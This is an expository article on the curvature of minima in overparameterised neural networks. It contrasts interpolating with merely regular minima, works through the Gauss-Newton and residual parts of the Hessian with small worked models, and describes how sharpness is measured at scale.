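# Interpolating and regular minima in overparameterised neural networks, and how their curvature differs

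## Two kinds of minimum: fitting every example, or balancing them

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the function's outputs match a set of examples, and it usually ends near a minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the average error. At an interpolating minimum, the network reproduces every training label exactly. At other minima some error remains, and any small change that reduces it on one example raises the total error on the others by at least as much. The curvature of a minimum is roughly how steeply the error rises around it, and it limits the step size at which training can settle there. Many researchers also suspect that networks at gently curved minima predict better on new data, though the evidence is disputed.

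### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and let $\theta$ stand for the full list of parameters. Each example has a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$, a number that grows as the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ moves away from the label. The training loss is the average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta).$$

When the labels are numbers, the usual choice is squared loss, $\ell_i=\tfrac12\,(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2$, where the output minus the label, $f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$, is called the residual. Classifiers, including language models that predict the next word, mostly train on cross-entropy instead. The softmax function turns the network's outputs into positive probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. No finite output makes that probability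 exactly one, so the loss on an example can approach zero but never reach it. An overparameterised network trained with cross-entropy therefore has only a limit at infinity and no minimum to analyse. For this reason, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, used squared loss even to train image classifiers.

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one per parameter, and it is zero at a minimum. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. The curvature is large in a steep valley, zero where the loss is flat to second order, and negative where the loss bends downwards. A minimum has no negative eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Because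 the training loss is an average over examples, its gradient is the average of the per-example gradients $g_i$, and its Hessian is the average of the per-example Hessians $H_i$. The two kinds of minimum differ because the $g_i$ can average to zero even when none of them is zero.

Full-batch gradient descent repeats the update $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the gradient noisier. An epoch is one pass over the data.

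Users of a network want a low training loss only as a means to a low test error, which is the error on new examples from the same source. The training loss can keep falling after the test error starts to rise, as happened with more epochs in the language-model experiments of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where test error was measured as the loss on held-out text.

### When an exact fit exists

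To fit $N$ examples exactly, a network with $D$ parameters and $q$ outputs must satisfy $qN$ equations. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the problem overdetermined if $D<qN$ and overparameterised if $D>qN$. An overdetermined problem generically has no exact solution, while an overparameterised one typically has infinitely many. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that with $D$ parameters and $N$ single-output examples, the global minima usually form a surface of dimension $D-N$. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 such examples would then have a 950,000-dimensional surface of exact fits, along which the parameters can move without changing the loss.

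As Chemnitz and colleagues state the result, for almost every data set the exact fits either form such a surface or do not exist. The parameter count alone does not guarantee that they exist; the network must also be expressive enough for the data. When exact fits do exist, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the remaining question is which of them training reaches, since they can behave very differently away from the training data.

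### The definitions

Mulayoff and Michaeli consider a minimum $\theta^*$ at which the loss is twice differentiable, and define two classes:

- $\theta^*$ is interpolating if, for every example, the gradient $g_i$ is zero and the Hessian $H_i$ has no negative eigenvalue.
- $\theta^*$ is regular if, for every example, the Hessian $H_i$ has no negative eigenvalue. The gradients $g_i$ need only average to zero, as they do at any minimum.

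Every interpolating minimum is therefore regular, so the useful contrast is between interpolating and non-interpolating minima. At a non-interpolating minimum, at least one example has a nonzero gradient.

With squared loss, an exact fit always meets the interpolating definition. The loss on an example cannot go below zero, so an example with zero loss is at a minimum of its own loss, where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards. However, a point can also meet the definition without an exact fit. The gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the residual times the gradient of the output, so it is zero wherever the output's gradient is zero. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) mentions the loss $(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(w))^2$, where ReLU, a common building block of networks, returns its input if positive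 and zero otherwise. For every $w<0$ the loss is 1, but its gradient and Hessian are both zero, so the point meets the definition. Adding a trainable constant to the output rules this out, because the output always changes at rate 1 with that constant, so the gradient can be zero only if the residual is zero. Mulayoff and Michaeli clearly intend the exact fit, and "interpolating" has that sense from here on.

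The Hessian condition for regular minima limits how much the examples can conflict. Near $\theta^*$, a small move $\delta$ changes the loss on example $i$ by about $g_i^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_i\,\delta$. If $H_i$ has no negative eigenvalue, the second term is never negative, so a move can lower that example's loss at a linear rate but not an accelerating one. Mulayoff and Michaeli write that such a minimum "does not involve a major disagreement" among the training points.

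Other authors use "regular" differently. Chemnitz and colleagues call a minimum regular if it fits every example exactly and the linearised SGD updates satisfy certain conditions in the directions perpendicular to the surface of exact fits. In those directions, the update $A$ for every mini-batch must be invertible, as must $I - A$, and no finite set of proper subspaces may be invariant under all the updates. Every regular minimum in this sense interpolates, so a reader can badly misapply a theorem from one literature to the other. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) uses the word in a further sense, to describe a "regular manifold" of interpolating parameters.

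### One parameter, two targets

A model that outputs a single parameter $\theta$ for every input cannot fit two examples with labels $1$ and $-1$. The losses are $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, and their average, $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12$, has its minimum at $\theta=0$, where the training loss is still $\tfrac12$. The per-example gradients there are $-1$ and $+1$, which cancel, but neither is zero, so the minimum is non-interpolating. It is regular because both per-example Hessians equal 1.

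Changing the second label to $1$ makes both losses $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and moves the minimum to $\theta=1$, where the training loss and each example's gradient are zero. This minimum interpolates, and its Hessian is again $1$.

So we can't tell from the sharpness of a minimum alone whether the network has fitted its data. But SGD behaves differently at the two minima. With one example per batch, an update from $\theta=0$ in the conflicting case moves the parameter by $\eta$ towards one of the two labels, while at the interpolating minimum every batch gives an update of zero.

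The Hessians are equal here because the output is linear in $\theta$. If the output is nonlinear, the residuals also affect the curvature, and a minimum can fail to be regular. Suppose the first example still has label $-1$ and output $\theta$, while the second has label $1$ and output $\theta+\tfrac34\theta^2$. At $\theta=0$ the gradients are still $+1$ and $-1$, but the second example's Hessian is now $-\tfrac12$. The average Hessian is $\tfrac14$, so $\theta=0$ is still a local minimum, because the first example's positive curvature outweighs the second's negative curvature.

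### Why a large network can miss an exact fit

The simplest obstacle to fitting every example is contradictory data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) calls a data set consistent if identical inputs always have identical labels. No network, however wide, can fit an inconsistent data set, because it gives only one output per input. Two copies of an image with labels $1$ and $-1$ reproduce the conflict in the toy model. Language data contain many such cases. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which different sentences continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". A model minimises its cross-entropy by matching the observed frequencies, and this minimum equals the entropy of the data, which is positive. If two words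 follow a context equally often and the vocabulary contains no others, the lowest average loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. At that minimum, the losses for the two words have derivatives $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$ with respect to the difference between the two outputs. Longer contexts repeat less often, so this obstacle weakens as the context grows.

Even with consistent data, training can stop at a poor local minimum. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, give a short argument that shows what such a point requires. With squared loss, the gradient of the training loss is proportional to the sum of the output gradients, each weighted by its residual:

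$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)=0 .$$

If the $n$ output gradients are linearly independent, the only solution is for every residual to be zero. A non-interpolating minimum therefore needs linearly dependent output gradients. In the toy model, both gradients equal 1, so they are dependent. Independence is easy to achieve when there are many more parameters than examples. For two-layer ReLU networks, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that it holds in most of parameter space, measured by the number of regions, where each region is defined by which neurons are active on which examples. If the first layer has at least about as many weights as there are examples, and the width meets a mild condition, all but a small fraction of the regions contain no poor differentiable minimum.

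This does not rule out poor local minima. Ding and colleagues prove that they can exist at any width and depth, for smooth activation functions as well as ReLU. For smooth functions, their most general theorem needs specially chosen labels, but for a single hidden layer of sigmoid units with one-dimensional inputs and at least five examples, the labels that produce poor minima fill a region of positive volume. We also can't tell from a count of regions where training will go. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, simulated 10,000 training runs in which a "student" network imitates a "teacher" with 17 hidden units. When the student also had 17 units, it often got trapped at one of several discrete loss levels because a few of its units pointed the wrong way and the others had adjusted to cancel the resulting gradient. Adding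 two units to the student strongly suppressed these traps. The experiment concerns error over the whole input distribution, and "overparameterised" there means wider than the teacher, so it applies to finite training sets only by analogy.

In the two-layer ReLU networks studied in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), when there are many more examples than input dimensions, training converges to a stationary point that does not interpolate the data. The network still predicts well on new data at this point, even though it is large enough to fit every training example.

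A third obstacle is the step size. Gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, and exact fits to noisy labels can be very sharp. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that, with one-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, a two-layer ReLU network can converge to an exact fit only if the step size is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Making the network wider does not relax this limit.

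People often stop training before it converges. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports language models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, whose test loss was lowest after about four passes over web text and about three over code. Those models had 2.5 distinct training tokens (words or word pieces) per parameter, so by a simple count they were not overparameterised. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes a similar choice for a model with more parameters (300 million) than training tokens (200 million), whose best run at the default settings lasted eight passes. A network stopped early is generally not at a minimum, because its average gradient is not zero, so theorems about minima apply to it only approximately.

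### Weight decay changes the objective

Most practitioners also train with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. For gradient descent and SGD, this amounts to minimising $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In the toy model with both labels at $1$, the minimum moves to $\theta=1/(1+2\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.1$ that is about $0.83$, where each example has a gradient of about $-0.17$, which the penalty's gradient cancels. Although $\theta=1$ still fits both examples exactly, it no longer minimises the penalised loss, and training settles at a point that doesn't minimise the original loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$.

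Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* that, as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the penalised solutions approach the exact fits with the smallest parameter norm. Few exact fits have this smallest norm, and they are much harder to guarantee. For two-layer ReLU networks with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, a width of order $n/d$ makes regions with poor minima rare when there is no penalty. With a penalty, Boursier and colleagues need a width of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$, and they use a special data set to show that this cannot be improved in general. For 100 examples in 10 dimensions, ignoring constants, the required width rises from 10 neurons without a penalty to $10^{20}$ with one.

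Weight decay is not equivalent to a squared-norm penalty under Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, so the penalised objective only approximately describes training in that case. Where the equivalence holds, the penalty adds $2\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so a reported sharpness depends on whether the loss included the penalty.

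## How exact fit changes the Hessian

With squared loss, the Hessian of the training loss is the sum of two matrices. The first depends only on how quickly the network's outputs change with the parameters. The second is proportional to the remaining errors, so it vanishes when the network fits every label. Only the first matrix remains at such a minimum, which makes its curvature easier to analyse than that of other minima.

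### The Gauss-Newton part and the residual part

Let $f_i$ stand for the output $f_\theta(x_i)$ and $r_i=f_i-y_i$ for the residual. The loss on one example is $\tfrac12 r_i^2$, and its gradient is $r_i\nabla f_i$. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

$$H_i=\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^\top+r_i\,\nabla^2 f_i .$$

Now stack the $n$ output gradients as the rows of a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, which has one row per example and one column per parameter. Averaging the $H_i$ gives the Hessian of the training loss:

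$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n J^\top J}_{\text{Gauss-Newton part}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\nabla^2 f_i}_{\text{residual part}} .$$

The Gauss-Newton part is named after the Gauss-Newton method for least-squares problems, which uses it in place of the full Hessian. Its curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $\|Jv\|^2/n$, the mean squared rate at which the outputs change along $v$. This can be zero but never negative. The curvature of the residual part can be positive or negative, because the residuals and the second derivatives can each have either sign.

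The earlier one-parameter example of a minimum that is not regular shows how much the residual part can matter. At $\theta=0$ both outputs have derivative 1, so the Gauss-Newton part is 1. The second output, $\theta+\tfrac34\theta^2$, has residual $-1$ and second derivative $\tfrac32$, so after averaging the residual part is $-\tfrac34$ and the Hessian is $\tfrac14$. If the second output is $\theta-\tfrac34\theta^2$ instead, the residual part is $+\tfrac34$ and the Hessian is $\tfrac74$. The two models have the same outputs, residuals and output gradients at $\theta=0$, but one minimum is seven times as sharp as the other.

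The residual part can also curve the loss in directions where the Gauss-Newton part is flat. At a minimum of the loss, this curvature cannot be negative, because the Gauss-Newton part has no positive curvature in those directions to offset it.

If no output has a second derivative larger than $M$ in any direction, the residual part changes the curvature in any direction by at most $M$ times the root-mean-square residual, which is $M\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}}$. This bound shrinks as the training loss falls, but it stays above zero when the labels are noisy and the network does not fit the noise. Qiao and colleagues describe handling the residual part as the main technical innovation in their analysis of noisy data, since earlier work had assumed an exact fit and could drop it. They separately bound the contributions of the label noise and of the network's error against the true function. Together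 these add a term of order $\sigma+\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$ to their final result, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and MSE is the mean squared error against the true function.

### What is left at an exact fit

When every residual is zero, the Hessian is $H=\tfrac1n J^\top J$. It has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most $n$, because $J$ has only $n$ rows. (With $q$ outputs per example, $J$ has $qn$ rows, and the limit is $qn$.)

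The nonzero eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are also those of a much smaller matrix, the $n\times n$ tangent kernel $K=JJ^\top$. Its entry for examples $i$ and $j$ is the inner product $\nabla f_i\cdot\nabla f_j$, which measures how far a gradient step on one example moves the output on the other. If $J^\top J v=\lambda v$ with $\lambda\neq0$, then multiplying both sides by $J$ gives $K(Jv)=\lambda(Jv)$, and $Jv$ cannot be zero. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $K$, and the same argument works in reverse. At an exact fit, the sharpness is therefore the largest eigenvalue of $K/n$, and the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the output gradients.

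The sharpness thus depends on both the lengths of the output gradients and how closely they align. For two examples whose output gradients have length 1 and inner product $c$, the eigenvalues of $K/2$ are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. The trace is always 1, but the sharpness rises from $\tfrac12$ at $c=0$, where the gradients are perpendicular, to 1 at $c=1$, where they coincide.

The Hessian has exactly $n$ positive eigenvalues if the output gradients are linearly independent, or equivalently, if the tangent kernel has no zero eigenvalue. An exact fit does not guarantee linear independence. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* gives a counterexample in which every label equals the same constant $c$. A two-layer network can fit such data by setting all its weights and hidden biases to zero and its output bias to $c$. Every example then has the same output gradient, so the Hessian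 has only one positive eigenvalue, however many examples there are.

### Two parameters whose product is the output

The smallest model that shows most of these effects has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and output $f=ab$. It is a two-layer linear network with one neuron per layer and an input of 1. The output gradient is $(b,a)$, and for a label $y$ the Hessian of the loss $\tfrac12(ab-y)^2$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix}+(ab-y)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

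With label 1, the exact fits form the curve $ab=1$, a hyperbola with two branches, and all points on it give the same function. On this curve, the residual part of the Hessian is zero, and the eigenvalues are $a^2+b^2$ and $0$. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve. The sharpness is the squared distance from the origin. It is $4.25$ at $(2,0.5)$ and $2$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the two flattest exact fits.

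Suppose that the same input occurs twice, with contradictory labels 0 and 2. The average loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+\tfrac12$, which differs from the loss for label 1 only by a constant, so the minima still lie on $ab=1$ and the average Hessian is unchanged. At these minima the residuals are $+1$ and $-1$. The model output $ab$ has the same second derivatives for both examples, so the residual parts of their Hessians cancel.

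The cancellation does not extend to the individual examples. At $(1,1)$ their Hessians are

$$H_{y=0}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_{y=2}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian for the example with label 0 has eigenvalues $3$ and $-1$, so this minimum is not regular. No other point on the curve is regular either, because the determinant of that Hessian is $-3$ along the whole curve.

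With labels $1-s$ and $1+s$, the Hessian of the loss on the example with the lower label has eigenvalues $2+s$ and $-s$ at $(1,1)$, so regularity fails for every $s>0$, however small. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe regular minima as those without a major disagreement among the examples, but in this model any disagreement violates the condition.

Ordinary networks have the same difficulty. For a single training example, the Gauss-Newton part is $\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top$, which has positive curvature in only one direction. It is zero in all the perpendicular directions, so $r_i\nabla^2f_i$ must have no negative curvature there. In a two-layer ReLU network with one output, each neuron that is active on an input $x$ contributes an output weight multiplied by a linear function of its input weights, much as in $f=ab$. The matrix $\nabla^2f_i$ therefore has one positive and one negative eigenvalue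 for each active neuron (unless the neurons have no biases and $x$ is zero). The Gauss-Newton part can remove at most one negative eigenvalue, so if an example has a nonzero residual and activates two or more neurons, its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A typical input to a wide network activates many neurons, so minima that are regular without interpolating should be rare.

The condition holds automatically when the outputs are linear in the trained parameters, for instance when only the last layer is trained, because then $\nabla^2f_i=0$. Every minimum of such a model is therefore regular. Results about regular minima that do not interpolate apply directly to these models, but only approximately to most other networks.

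### How accurate the Gauss-Newton part is near an exact fit

Training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so it matters how quickly the Gauss-Newton formula $H=\tfrac1nJ^\top J$ becomes inaccurate away from an exact fit. For the model $f=ab$ with label 1, the determinant of the full Hessian is $(1-ab)(3ab-1)$. This is negative whenever $ab>1$, so there are points with a negative eigenvalue arbitrarily close to every exact fit. At $(1.1,1.1)$, where the loss is about 0.02, the full Hessian has eigenvalues $2.63$ and $-0.21$, while the Gauss-Newton part has eigenvalues $2.42$ and $0$. The Gauss-Newton part therefore underestimates the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) by about 8% and misses the negative curvature.

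Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, study this problem for least squares with a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-d\|^2$, where $d$ is a chosen reference point. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. They define the relative error as the largest value, over all directions, of the difference between the true curvature and the penalised Gauss-Newton curvature, divided by the latter. Without the penalty, the Gauss-Newton curvature would be zero in the flat directions, and the relative error could be infinite.

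Their main theorem concerns the set of points where the penalised loss is below a fixed small multiple of $\lambda$. Every global minimum lies in this set and has a relative error below $(1+\sqrt2)/8\approx0.30$. The set also contains a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and the relative error is at least $15/8$. In the flat direction that the proof constructs, the Gauss-Newton curvature is $\lambda$ and the true curvature is at most $-\tfrac78\lambda$.

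A low loss constrains the residuals less than a zero gradient does. In the low-loss set, the residuals can be of order $\sqrt\lambda$. For small $\lambda$ this is much larger than $\lambda$, so the residual part can overwhelm the only curvature that the Gauss-Newton part has in the flat directions. At a minimum, the gradient of the fit must cancel the gradient of the penalty, which forces the residuals down to order $\lambda$. Rhee and Byun note that a simpler argument gives a relative error of at most $1/8$ at zero-gradient points that meet their conditions.

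The theorem assumes smooth outputs, more parameters than outputs, and linearly independent output gradients at the reference exact fit. It also assumes that the set of parameters producing the same outputs is curved, like the hyperbola $ab=1$, and that its curvature stays within a factor of two as the labels vary. If that set is flat because the outputs are locally linear, the residual part of the Hessian is zero, so the Gauss-Newton part equals the full Hessian.

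So a low training loss is enough for a good estimate of the sharpness, provided that $M\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}}$ is small compared with the sharpness, but it is not enough for the small eigenvalues. If training stops just short of an exact fit, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues that disappear once the residuals reach zero.

### The surface of exact fits

The curve $ab=1$ is an example of the surface of exact fits described earlier. For a network with $D$ parameters and $n$ single-output examples, this surface usually has dimension $D-n$. Cooper proves this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* when $n<D$, the inputs are distinct, and the network's output is a smooth function of its parameters. The labels may first need an arbitrarily small change, and the theorem does not establish that any exact fits exist. With $q$ outputs per example, the dimension is $D-qn$ (Cooper,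 2020, *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*).

The proof uses the map from the $D$ parameters to the $n$ residuals. The exact fits are the points where this map is zero. If the output gradients are linearly independent at all of these points, the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension $D - n$. Sard's theorem implies that independence can fail only for a set of label vectors with zero volume. If the given labels are in that set, an arbitrarily small shift will move them out of it.

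The model $f=ab$ shows why the label shift can be necessary. With label 0, the exact fits are the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin. At that point the output gradient is zero and the set of exact fits is not a smooth curve. Changing the label to any $\varepsilon\neq0$ replaces the two lines with the smooth hyperbola $ab=\varepsilon$.

Cooper proves separately that exact fits exist if the last hidden layer has at least $n$ neurons and the activation function is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which they remain distinct and places each neuron's threshold just before one example. The leftmost example then activates one neuron, the next activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time. The conditions exclude ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but allow a smoothed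 version. They also exclude sigmoid and tanh, which are not zero for negative inputs.

On this surface, when the output gradients are linearly independent, the Hessian has exactly $n$ positive eigenvalues and $D-n$ zero eigenvalues. The zero-curvature directions are those along the surface. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), which samples minima by moving along such surfaces, relies on the looser bound that $n$ examples impose at most $n$ constraints, leaving at least $D-n$ free directions.

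At exceptional points, there can be more zero eigenvalues than directions along the surface. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) analyses minima created by splitting one neuron into two copies with the same input weights, with the original output weight divided between them in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ leaves the function the same. Moving the two copies' input weights in opposite directions, by amounts proportional to $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, also has zero curvature, because the first-order changes in the output cancel. The output generally does change at second order, and because the loss is quadratic in the output error, the loss grows at most as the fourth power of the distance moved. The Hessian alone therefore cannot be used to tell such a direction from one in which the loss stays at zero.

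The set of exact fits can also fail to be one smooth surface. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider data that a smaller network already fits exactly. In a wider two-layer network, splitting neurons and adding neurons that cancel one another produces a connected union of flat pieces. There are 12 pieces when the network has three hidden neurons but needs only two, and 60 when it has four but needs three. For suitable smooth activation functions, these pieces contain every exact fit when infinitely many examples cover the whole input space, but with finitely many examples there may be others.

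A Hessian can have many zero eigenvalues and no negative ones even where the network does not fit the data exactly. For networks with at least four layers, Cooper describes a set of points where the last layer's weights and those of two earlier layers are all zero. At these points the network outputs the same constant for every input, so it cannot fit data whose labels differ. Yet the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and $D-1$ zero eigenvalues, which is more zeros than at a typical exact fit to many examples.

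### Moving along the surface

*Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) presents a numerical method for following these surfaces. The method starts from a trained network and uses that network's outputs as the labels. The network fits these labels exactly, so the Hessian of the new loss is just its Gauss-Newton part, even if the network makes errors on the original labels. The method takes a small step in a random direction with almost no curvature, then a few gradient steps to restore the outputs. When the loss rises above a threshold, the method recomputes the flat directions, because these change as the parameters change. A direction counts as flat if its eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest one, between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the path stays near the surface but not exactly on it.

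A test of the method used recurrent networks with 64 units that had learned to remember three binary values. The networks originally stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points of their internal state. After a walk along the flat directions, the fixed points had disappeared and the internal state kept moving within eight separate regions, although the task loss had stayed below 0.01. Some networks found by steering the walk towards different internal representations were less robust to disturbances of their internal state. So networks that behave almost identically on the training task can differ considerably in other conditions, even when a path of low loss connects them.

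*A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* describes the loss near the surface with a formula. If the output gradients are linearly independent, each nearby point can be written as $\theta=p+\delta$, where $p$ is the closest exact fit and $\delta$ is perpendicular to the surface. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(p+\delta)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(p)\,\delta+O(\|\delta\|^3),$$

where $H(p)$ is the Hessian at $p$. Locally, the loss is a valley whose floor is the surface and whose walls change in steepness from place to place. The gradient perpendicular to the surface is proportional to $\|\delta\|$, while the gradient along it is at most of order $\|\delta\|^2$. Gradient descent with a small step size therefore falls to the floor quickly and then stops, with little movement along it. If something keeps the parameters away from the floor, the weaker gradient has time to act, which is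 how oscillation or noise can make them drift towards flatter fits.

How much such a drift could reduce the sharpness depends on the loss surface. The same paper gives the loss $(\theta_1/\theta_2-1)^2$, whose minima lie on the line $\theta_1=\theta_2$ and have sharpness $4/\theta_1^2$. The sharpness falls towards zero as the parameters grow, so no minimum is the flattest. On other surfaces, the sharpness has several local minima among the exact fits. In another of the paper's two-parameter examples, it has a global minimum of 2 and a separate local minimum of 6, and the paper's method can end at either, depending on where it starts.

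### How flat a deep linear network can be

For deep linear networks, the sharpness of the minima has a positive lower limit. These networks multiply the input by a series of weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ with no activation function between them. They can compute only linear functions, but the loss is still a nonlinear function of the weights. The case of one neuron per layer, with output $a_1a_2\cdots a_L$ and a positive label $w$, shows where the limit comes from. At an exact fit, the derivative of the output with respect to $a_k$ is $w/a_k$, so the sharpness is

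$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{w^2}{a_k^2}\;\ge\; L\,w^{2-2/L}.$$

The inequality holds because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, with equality when all the weights have the same size. For $w=1$ and $L=2$, the bound is 2, which is the value at $(1,1)$ in the model $f=ab$.

Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, extend this to networks of any width and data of any dimension, with a single output. Let $w^*$ be the smallest vector of coefficients that solves the linear regression problem, $a$ the mean squared size of the inputs along the direction of $w^*$, and $\Lambda$ the largest such value in any direction. With the factor of $\tfrac12$ in the squared loss, which Marion and Chizat omit, the lowest possible sharpness $S_{\min}$ satisfies

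$$L\,a\,\|w^*\|^{2-2/L}\;\le\; S_{\min}\;\le\;\|w^*\|^{2-2/L}\sqrt{(2L-1)\Lambda^2+(L-1)^2a^2}.$$

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, then $\Lambda=a$ and the two bounds coincide. The limit grows linearly with depth when $\|w^*\|=1$, so the minima of a ten-layer network are at least five times as sharp as the flattest minimum of a two-layer network that computes the same function.

The bound applies whether or not the network fits the labels exactly. In linear regression, the residuals at the minimum satisfy $\sum_i r_ix_i=0$. The second derivatives of a deep linear network's output are linear in the input, so the residual part of the Hessian is a sum of terms $r_ix_i$ multiplied by fixed coefficients, which is zero. This generalises the cancellation for $f=ab$ with labels 0 and 2. For these networks, the remaining error cannot be inferred from the Hessian at a global minimum.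 Nonlinear networks generally lack this cancellation, so conclusions about inexact fits in deep linear networks may not carry over to them.

Marion and Chizat also ask how close training comes to the lower limit, $S_{\min}$. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, when there are more examples than input dimensions and the inputs vary in every direction. They prove that if training starts from small random weights, or from matrices close to the identity, the final sharpness is at most a constant multiple of $S_{\min}$. The constant depends mainly on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions, and not on width or depth. The sharpness stays within this bound because the weight matrices end up with similar norms, close to the smallest that can produce $w^*$. Noise cannot explain the result, since the training has no randomness after initialisation.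 In their experiments with gradient descent, networks that started from larger weights ended at sharper minima, up to the limit set by the step size.

The sharpness of the minima themselves has no corresponding upper limit. Multiplying one weight matrix by a constant and dividing the next by it leaves the function unchanged, but the sharpness grows without bound as the constant increases. In Marion and Chizat's setting, all global minima compute the same function and so have the same test error, however much their sharpness differs.

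## Measuring the top eigenvalue and comparing it fairly

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, which would fill four terabytes at 32 bits each. Researchers therefore estimate its largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, without storing the matrix. This is feasible even for large language models, but comparing two estimates requires care because sharpness depends on the scale of the loss, the data and how the weights are scaled. It can change even if the predictions stay the same.

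### Computing sharpness without the Hessian

The standard methods need only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector $v$. This product, $Hv$, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Automatic differentiation, the technique that software uses to compute gradients, can also produce $Hv$ without this approximation, by differentiating the number $v^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}$. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use the two-gradient version because it suits models whose parameters are spread across many processors. The distance $\varepsilon$ must be small enough that the curvature barely changes between the two points, but large enough that rounding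 errors don't swamp the difference between the gradients. On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, a few large eigenvalues stood out for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$, the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix.

Power iteration is the simplest way to get the sharpness from these products. It starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $H$, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate, and $v^\top Hv$ approaches that eigenvalue. This can be slow. If the top two eigenvalues are 10 and 9 and their components start out equal, the second takes 44 steps to fall to 1% of the first. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be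 negative away from a minimum.

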